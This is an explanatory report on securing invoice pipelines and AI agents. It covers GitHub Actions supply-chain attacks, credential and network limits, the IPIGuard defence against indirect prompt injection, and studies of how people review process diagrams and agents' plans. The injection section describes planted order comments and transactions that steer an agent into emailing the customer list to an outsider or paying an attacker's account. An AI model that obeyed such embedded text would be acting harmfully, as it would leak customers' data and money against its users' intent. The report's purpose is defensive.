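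A lockfile preserves harmful code as faithfully as good code, and GitHub advises developers to review dependencies before locking them. A locked action can also download other software while it runs. CrowdStrike found that the attackers who moved the trivy-action tags also compromised version 0.69.4 of the Trivy scanner. The action downloads the scanner separately, so locking the action may not lock the scanner's version.

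### Limits on credentials and network access

When a company can't be sure what a step's code does, it can limit what the code has access to. The exchange-rate step has to contact one rate service, but it doesn't need the customer list, the ledger password or the email account. If the step can reach only the rate service, malicious code in it could still return wrong rates but couldn't steal customer data.

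Many pipelines have had much broader access than that. Houwing (2026) recounts in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that every GitHub workflow originally received a token that could read and write almost everything in its repository. GitHub made the token read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories, and existing ones had to opt in.

The lifetime of a credential also matters. GitHub's tokens expire within 24 hours, so attackers had little time to use the ones that tj-actions leaked. The trivy attackers, by contrast, used credentials from a breach less than three weeks earlier, according to Snyk. Aqua Security, which publishes the scanner, responded by replacing its credentials and moving away from long-lived tokens, according to its *Trivy supply chain attack* (2026).

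GitHub's March plan also includes secrets restricted to a particular workflow, branch or environment. This would keep the secrets from an altered workflow. It would help less against a moved tag, because the malicious action runs inside a workflow that is allowed to use the secrets.

Network limits can stop stolen data from leaving. GitHub plans a firewall that will let a pipeline contact only approved addresses. It runs outside the pipeline's machine, so an attacker who controls the machine can't turn it off. In an update on its work up to July 2026, GitHub describes the firewall as a technical preview that logs traffic but doesn't block it yet.

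Logging alone can be useful. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* reports that StepSecurity's monitoring software detected the attack through an unexpected network connection. Blocking traffic to unknown addresses doesn't prevent every leak, though. The tj-actions secrets appeared in the pipelines' own logs, and investigators found no evidence that the code had sent them anywhere else.

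In October 2026, GitHub released a sandbox that applies similar limits to its Copilot agent. It restricts the files, network connections and credentials available to the agent's tools, including local servers that use the Model Context Protocol. GitHub also has a separate firewall, in public preview, that screens the software packages pipelines and coding agents download and can hold back newly released packages for a set period.

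The two kinds of system have also begun to merge. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a tool that turns a task written in plain English into an ordinary workflow file, which then runs a coding agent inside the pipeline. A reviewer of that file has to consider both the code behind each action and what the agent might do.

### Planning before reading untrusted data

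An agent's step can also go wrong when its code hasn't changed. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. For example, a comment in one of the exported orders could tell the agent to email the whole customer list to an outside address. In an agent loop, the model could make that tool call next.

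*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by having the model plan the tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. The planner receives only the user's request, the tool descriptions and trusted background information. It writes a DAG of tool calls and marks any argument whose value isn't available yet as unknown. The agent then goes through the graph in order and fills in the unknown arguments from the results of earlier calls.

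An agent can't always plan everything at the start, so IPIGuard lets it add calls later that only read data, but not calls that change anything, such as sending an email or making a payment.

An and colleagues tested IPIGuard on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tasks. With GPT-4o-mini and the most effective of four known attacks, the attacker succeeded in 171 of 629 cases without a defence and in 4 with IPIGuard. With no attack, the agent completed 65 of 97 tasks with IPIGuard and 66 without it. IPIGuard increased the time per task from 7.1 to 13.9 seconds and more than doubled the number of tokens.

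A much simpler defence gave most of the same protection. It allowed only tools chosen to suit the user's request, which cut successful attacks to 31 and used fewer tokens than having no defence. The planned graph was clearly safer, but a company that can't use one could still gain a lot from a short list of permitted tools.

These results come from models that newer ones have since replaced. The four attacks also existed before IPIGuard, so the test doesn't show how well IPIGuard would resist an attacker who knew how it worked.

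### The right tool with the wrong arguments

A fixed graph determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, but it can't specify arguments that aren't known when the plan is made. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to pay Spotify the difference after a price increase. The plan is to read the recent transactions and then send money, so the recipient and amount are unknown until the agent has done the reading. One of the transactions contains an instruction to send as much money as possible to another account. The attacker doesn't need to add a step, because the plan already includes a payment and the model only has to fill in the wrong account and amount.

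IPIGuard counters this with a decoy. When the model is about to fill in unknown arguments, IPIGuard prompts it to write a separate tool call for any new instruction it finds in the data. The software returns a false confirmation without executing that call, so the model treats the injected task as finished and goes back to the user's payment. In the example, the agent then sends $5 to Spotify.

An and colleagues also tested the system without some of its parts, using the same model and attack. The fixed graph alone let 20 of the 629 attacks succeed, so it provided most of the protection, and adding the decoy reduced this number to 2. Allowing extra read-only calls as well raised it to 4, but increased the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 52 to 69 percent.

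The decoy still relies on the model to recognise an instruction. An order comment such as "our billing address has changed to the one below" looks like ordinary data, so the model might use that address in step F. The graph would be the same whether the invoice went to the customer or to a thief. A stricter design would have ordinary software copy each address from the customer database and reject any other. The manager could also approve the list of addresses along with the invoices, so that the sending tool could check each address against the list.

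A read-only call can leak private data, because a request to a website can include that data in the URL. An and colleagues are therefore too generous when they treat read-only calls as safe and say that visiting a website chosen by the attacker has no real-world impact. An agent that is allowed to add such calls needs the same network limits as a pipeline.

IPIGuard also depends on the tools themselves being trustworthy. If an attacker replaced the code behind the email tool, as others did with trivy-action, the agent could follow its graph exactly, with every argument correct, and still leak the customer list.

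## How well do people judge process diagrams and agents' plans?

The manager in the invoice run approves invoices, but somebody may also have to approve the agent's plan. Since the 2000s, researchers have tested how well people read business process diagrams, and more recently they have tested how well people review agents' plans. Reviewing is harder than reading, because a person can understand every step of a bad plan and still approve it.

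### How complicated is a diagram?

Process diagrams show splits and joins with symbols called connectors. After an AND split, every branch runs. After an XOR split, exactly one branch runs. After an OR split, one or more branches run. A join of the same type normally brings the branches back together.

This is the invoice run with connectors, including the step that closes the month (G). Brackets enclose the branches of a split, and vertical bars separate the branches.

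```
start
AND [ A: export orders | B: fetch rates ]
C: compute invoices
AND [ D: manager decides, XOR [ F: send invoices | nothing ] | E: post to ledger ]
G: close the month
end
```

Each pair of brackets stands for two connectors, a split and its join, so the diagram has six connectors. Researchers measure the complexity of such diagrams in several ways.

| Measure | Definition | Invoice run |
|---|---|---|
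| Size | Number of steps, connectors, and start and end events | 15 |
| Average connector degree | Average number of arrows into and out of a connector | 3 |
| Nesting depth | Largest number of splits that enclose a single step | 2 |
| Control-flow complexity | Sum over all splits: 1 for an AND, n for an XOR with n branches, 2ⁿ − 1 for an OR with n branches | 4 |

The nesting depth is 2 because sending the invoices lies inside an XOR split that lies inside an AND split. The two AND splits add 1 each to the control-flow complexity, and the XOR split adds 2.

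Control-flow complexity counts the situations a reader has to consider after each split. An AND split leads to only one, because all its branches run. With three branches, an XOR split leads to three situations and an OR split leads to seven (any one branch, any two, or all three). In *Seven Process Modeling Guidelines (7PMG)*, Mendling, Reijers and van der Aalst (2009) report that Cardoso found a correlation between this measure and how complex people thought a process was.

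None of these measures shows whether the process is acceptable. In the diagram above, the agent can post the invoices before the manager decides. The company could prevent this by moving the ledger step:

```
C: compute invoices
D: manager decides
XOR [ AND [ E: post to ledger | F: send invoices ] | nothing ]
G: close the month
```

With the rest unchanged, the new diagram still has 15 elements, an average connector degree of 3, a nesting depth of 2 and a control-flow complexity of 4. These measures may help predict how hard a diagram is to read, but here they are the same for a plan that enforces approval before posting and one that doesn't.

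### What do readers find difficult?

For *What Makes Process Models Understandable?* (2007), Mendling, Reijers and Cardoso gave a questionnaire to 73 students on process modelling courses in Eindhoven, Madeira and Vienna. The students had to work out how a process behaves, such as whether one step must come before another or whether two steps can run in parallel. Each diagram had 25 tasks, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about how a diagram's size affects understanding.

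Students did worse on diagrams with more OR joins and a higher average connector degree. An OR join is difficult because it waits only for the branches that have started, so the reader has to remember which branches started at the split. Students who had spent longer learning about process models, especially about deadlocks and block structures, did better. But students' ratings of their own modelling skill poorly predicted how well they did.

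Reijers and Mendling published a fuller analysis in 2011, also with students from three universities. They found that both the reader and the diagram affected understanding, and the reader seemed to matter more. A replication with professional modellers supported this. But "experience" is a broad term, and Mendling, Recker and colleagues (2019) found that different reader characteristics were related to comprehension in different ways. Studies also disagree about the effects of some factors.

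A company could therefore test its reviewers instead of asking them whether they understand the notation. It could ask, for example, "Can the agent post the invoices before the manager decides?" Software can work out the answer from the diagram, so it could present the reviewer with a few such questions before accepting an approval. A wrong answer might mean the reviewer needs help or the diagram needs redrawing.

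### Seven guidelines and their evidence

The 2009 review gives seven guidelines based on the research. Much of the evidence comes from collections of real models, including the SAP reference model. The review also reports how 21 professional modellers in Germany and the Netherlands ranked the guidelines by how much each could make a diagram easier to understand. The last column of the table gives the average ranks, where 1 is the most helpful.

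| Guideline | Evidence | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Use as few elements as possible | Larger diagrams had more errors and tended to be harder to understand | 3.8 |
| Minimize the arrows at each element | More arrows per element went with more errors and poorer understanding | 4.1 |
| Use one start and one end | Diagrams with more starts and ends were more likely to have errors | 4.8 |
| Match every split with a join of the same type | Unstructured diagrams had more errors and were harder to understand | 2.8 |
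| Avoid OR connectors | Diagrams with only AND and XOR connectors had fewer errors | 5.0 |
| Label steps with a verb and an object | 29 postgraduate students found these labels less ambiguous and more useful | 4.0 |
| Divide a diagram that has more than 50 elements | Above this size, the probability of an error tended to exceed 50 percent | 3.5 |

The limit of 50 elements is based on data about modelling errors rather than reader comprehension. A comprehension test might give a lower limit. According to Column 2's conference report *Process model comprehension* (2009), Reijers himself thought the limit should be nearer 20 or 30. A diagram with 49 elements can therefore follow the guideline and still be too large for many reviewers.

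The labelling guideline matters especially for agents' plans because models write so many labels. A step called "invoice approval" could mean that the agent requests approval, that the manager gives it, or that the agent approves the invoices itself. "Request approval" rules out the last two. The clearer label tells the reviewer what the step is supposed to do, though it doesn't prove that the step does it.

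The ranking gives only rough guidance when two guidelines conflict. If the professionals had shown no preference, each guideline would have averaged a rank of 4, and most were close to that. They most clearly favoured matching splits with joins.

Mendling and colleagues demonstrate the guidelines on a Dutch government agency's process for handling complaints. The revised diagram has one start instead of three and one end instead of two, and it splits a connector with six arrows into two connectors. It also shows the archiving step separately for internal and external referrals, which adds an element but makes the structure clearer. Overall, the revision reduces the number of elements from 37 to 31 and permits the same behaviour as the original.

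The example shows that people can apply the guidelines to a real diagram, but the paper doesn't compare how well readers understood the two versions. The guidelines also don't address the content of a process. Both versions of the invoice run have a single start and end, matching connectors and no OR splits, but only one makes posting wait for approval.

### Layout, hierarchy and lists of rules

The most common further guideline the professionals suggested was to draw a process consistently from left to right or from top to bottom. The advice is plausible, since a reader who expects later steps on the right may overlook an arrow that goes back to the left. The 2009 review treats layout as a subject for further research rather than a proven effect.

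Other work catalogues ways to make large diagrams manageable. La Rosa, ter Hofstede and colleagues describe changes to a diagram's appearance, such as its layout and highlighting. La Rosa, Wohed and colleagues, in *Managing Process Model Complexity via Abstract Syntax Modifications*, describe changes to its structure, such as dividing it into modules or leaving out elements.

Dividing a diagram into levels should help most when the reviewer's question concerns a single module. If the outer diagram contains a box called "prepare invoices", a manager who cares only about approval can ignore what is inside. But someone who wants to know whether a change to the exchange rates can affect the ledger may have to open two boxes and remember the first while reading the second. The 2009 review recommends replacing part of a large diagram with a single box when that part has only one entry and one exit,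 which also limits how many connections the reader has to follow.

Lists of rules cause different problems. Haisjackl and colleagues gave people real process models in Declare, a rule-based language, and asked them to explain the processes. Most could handle a single rule well, but combinations were much harder. Symbols that looked like those in ordinary process diagrams but meant something else also caused trouble.

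A reviewer who approved the invoice run's rules one at a time could easily miss that two sensible rules together prevent the month from closing after a refusal. A program can check the whole list for such conflicts.

### Do people notice a flawed plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people, recruited online, with an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Each person worked through six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking a flight. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old.

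The experiment had four groups. One group could edit the plan before the run, one could correct the agent's actions during the run, one could do both, and one could do neither. The plans were numbered lists with up to three levels, such as 2, 2.1 and 2.1.1. Participants who could edit a plan could add, delete, rewrite and split steps.

The initial plans for the three high-risk tasks had flaws, and those for the three low-risk tasks were correct. The table shows how many people trusted each plan in the group that couldn't intervene. It also shows how often the agent produced the right result in that group and in the group that could edit only the plan.

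| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Right result, no involvement | Right result, plan editing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Flight booking | Correct | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Trip planning | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% |

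On average, 86 percent of this group trusted the flawed plans and 87 percent trusted the correct ones, so their trust gave almost no information about whether a plan was flawed. However, the flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier.

Some of that trust was reasonable. The experiment counted trust in a plan as correct only if the plan was of the highest quality. But the agent usually paid the credit card bill correctly despite the flaw in its plan, so participants who trusted that plan were right about the probable result.

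The currency task is clearer evidence of a mistake. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one main step. The agent could perform only one action per main step, so it always missed one. The tutorial had explained this rule, and participants who could edit the plan had a button for splitting steps, but the agent got the right result for only 10 to 13 percent of those participants. The plan's text mentioned everything the user wanted, so a reviewer had to think about how the software would execute it to see the problem.

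Editing also damaged good plans. He and colleagues rated each plan from 1 to 5, and the correct plans fell from 5 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8 after participants edited them. In the alarm task, success fell from 95 to 75 percent among participants who only edited. Overall, plans averaged 3.8 without editing and 3.6 or 3.7 with it.

People might do better if they had a reason to suspect a particular step. In this experiment, 104 of the 121 participants who could edit changed at least one plan, which suggests that being invited to edit may encourage people to make unnecessary changes. Others didn't look very hard, including one who wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

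Intervening during execution helped most in the trip task. The plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. When people could correct its actions, success rose from 6 to 23 percent. Across all six tasks, people who could intervene in both planning and execution got the right result 56 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who could intervene in neither. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and intervening took more mental effort.

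Reviewing the plan couldn't have prevented all the failures. The agent produced the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases where the plan had the highest rating, mostly because it used wrong values or failed to produce a valid action. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes. People are less likely to have become better at spotting a plausible but flawed plan. Participants who said they had more experience with language models weren't noticeably better at judging the plans.

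### Can an exercise make reviewers more careful?

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes a person think about something before continuing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such features on plans for writing tasks. In the assumptions exercise, participants chose a step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it. In the what-if exercise, they chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.

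In the invoice run, the first exercise might help someone notice that "export orders" relies on every order being final. The second might lead them to ask what happens if the manager refuses.

The experiment had 214 participants in four groups, which did the assumptions exercise, the what-if exercise, both in sequence, or neither. Everyone reviewed the same five texts, which GPT-4o had produced along with plans of four to six steps. Three of the plans had a planted error: an incorrect step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. The texts followed the plans, including their errors.

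In each task, participants first rated how ready the plan and the text were. They then did the exercise for their group, rated both again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted participants as over-relying on the AI if, in their feedback, they accepted work that contained a planted error.

Over-reliance was lowest after the assumptions exercise and highest after the what-if exercise. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who did no exercise. People who did the assumptions exercise were slightly more likely to change their rating than those who did no exercise, but this difference was no longer significant after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks.

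A second analysis of the feedback, which also adjusted for such differences, raises a more serious doubt. In that analysis, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions exercise as with no exercise (odds ratio 0.45), although the assumptions group had given the most accurate feedback in the simple averages.

The result for tasks with planted errors reverses in the same way. People were less accurate on these tasks in the simple averages but more accurate in the adjusted analysis. Someone may have accidentally swapped the labels for accurate and inaccurate feedback in the adjusted analysis. The assumptions exercise would have helped considerably if the labels were swapped, but it did harm if they are right. This uncertainty makes the experiment weak support for adding the exercise to an approval screen.

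The two exercises differed in format as well as in the kind of thinking they required. The assumptions exercise offered multiple-choice answers written by GPT-4o, which may have given participants useful hints, while the what-if exercise used a standard template.

Participants found the what-if exercise more helpful, but those who did it over-relied on the AI the most. To test whether a review screen works, a company should therefore plant a few errors and count how many people find them, as Ghosh and colleagues did, instead of only asking which screen people prefer.

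### Graph, list or code?

Both experiments on agents' plans presented the plans as text, mostly in short numbered steps. They show that people can miss a flaw in a list, but they don't show whether the same people would have found it in a graph. The experiments on process diagrams used arrows, but they tested whether readers understood a process, not whether they would approve the right one.

In a 2012 experiment by Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues, university students read descriptions of business processes either as written text or as diagrams in BPMN, a common notation. The text improved understanding among students with and without training in process descriptions, while the diagrams significantly improved it only among the trained students. A graph may therefore not be clearer than text to a manager who has never learned the notation.

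The best format also depends on the error. If a list puts "manager decides" fourth and "post to ledger" fifth, most readers would conclude that posting comes after the decision, even if the agent can do both at once. A graph with no arrow between the two steps shows that their order isn't fixed, provided the reader knows what a missing arrow means.

Code can show mistakes that both a list and a simple graph leave out. In the Claude Code script for checking and sending invoices, the agents still send the invoices after three failed checks. A list or simple graph could accurately give the steps as "compute, check, send", but only the code, or a graph with conditional edges, shows what happens after a failed check. A fair comparison would show different people the same plan, containing the same error, as a graph, a list or a script, and measure how often and how quickly they found the error.

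### What Claude Code shows before a run

According to Anthropic, the command-line version of Claude Code lists the planned phases before it runs a workflow script. For the invoice job, these might be "Compute", "Check" and "Send". The user can run the workflow, cancel it, or select "View raw script" to read the code first. A keyboard shortcut opens the script in an editor, and the user can add a comment when answering.

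If the user starts a bundled, saved or plugin workflow by name, the prompt also has an option to stop asking about that workflow in the current project. The option isn't available for a script the model has just written. It is convenient for a monthly job, but a workflow's name can stay the same while its code changes, as can a tag on a GitHub action. A company that uses the option should review the saved script after every edit.

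The desktop app shows a card with the workflow's name, the list of phases and a warning about token use. The user can allow the workflow once, always allow it, or deny it. Claude Code's non-interactive mode doesn't show this prompt, and permission rules or other software determine whether the workflow may start.

A phase is a title that the script gives to the agents that follow it. The list of phases can show that the workflow has no phase for approval, but not that the script sends invoices after a failed check, or how many agents the "Send" phase will start.

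The list also leaves out what happens to failed agents. When a script runs one agent per customer and one fails permanently, the run normally continues with an empty result in its place. Anthropic's sample script removes empty results at the end. If 3 of 400 invoice agents failed, a script like that would end with 397 results, and a report based on them could look complete. The phases would be the same whether or not the script compared the number of results with the number of customers.

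Once the run starts, the progress view shows the number of agents in each phase, and the user can open any agent to see its full prompt, recent tool calls and result. This is the first chance to see instructions that the script assembles from earlier agents' answers. In the invoice job, the first emails may already have gone out by then. Anthropic recommends running a large workflow on a small part of the job first to control costs. This would also let a reviewer inspect five real invoices before approving the other 395.

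### Reviewing a plan with hundreds of steps

If a plan lists each of 400 emails as a separate step, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each will need about 67 minutes and will probably not be reading carefully by the end. The steps need to be grouped, but grouping can hide an arrow that the reviewer needs to check.

The original invoice run, with its five arrows, could have three groups: "Prepare" (A, B and C), "Approve" (D) and "Deliver" (E and F). An arrow usually connects two groups if any step in one waits for any step in the other, so D → F produces an arrow from "Approve" to "Deliver". Most people would take this to mean that all delivery waits for approval, but the agent can still post to the ledger (E) before the manager decides. If the company added D → E to prevent this, the grouped drawing would look the same.

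Grouping can also make a correct plan look wrong. Suppose D → E is in place and someone groups computing the invoices (C) with posting them (E) as "Accounting". The grouped drawing then has a cycle that isn't in the plan. "Approve" (D) depends on "Accounting" because of C → D, and "Accounting" depends on "Approve" because of D → E.

Software can restore some of the lost information by testing every pair of steps behind an arrow between groups. If every step in the later group has every step in the earlier group as an ancestor, the drawing can use a solid arrow. Otherwise, it can use a dashed one and list the exceptions. For the original invoice run, the arrow from "Approve" to "Deliver" would be dashed, with the note "Post to ledger doesn't wait for the manager's decision". With one approval and 400 emails, there would be only 400 pairs to test for those steps, which takes a computer almost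 no time. (In a plan with alternative branches, the software would have to test for dominance instead.)

The way a summary groups repeated steps matters too. "Send 400 invoices" would be an accurate summary even if two of the invoices went to addresses that the agent had found in order comments. A safer method is to group steps only if they use the same tool, wait for the same steps and take each argument from the same kind of source. The summary would then have two lines:

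- 398 emails to addresses from the customer database
- 2 emails to addresses from order comments

The reviewer could see at once which two emails to examine, but only if the plan records where each argument comes from, as LLMCompiler's placeholders do for the outputs of earlier tasks.

Checking a random sample would probably miss a rare error. If 2 of 400 emails have the wrong address, a sample of 20 has only about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 40 do, the chance rises to about 88 percent. Sampling can therefore reveal a common fault, such as a bad layout, but a program should compare every address with the database.

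For a monthly job, software could also show what has changed since the last approved plan. A new step that reads order comments would then stand out, even among 400 familiar ones. The comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake already in the approved plan, so the company would still need to review the full plan occasionally.

Ordinary software should produce these counts and comparisons where possible. If the planning model writes the summary, the summary may describe the intended plan and repeat the model's mistake. A model could still help word the results for the manager.

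The approval screen could then show a question about the exceptions: "Two invoices will go to addresses that aren't in the customer database. Should the agent send them?" The manager would have to answer before the run could continue. Like the exercises that Ghosh and colleagues tested, this interrupts the reviewer, but it directs the reviewer to two particular emails instead of calling for careful thought about the whole plan.
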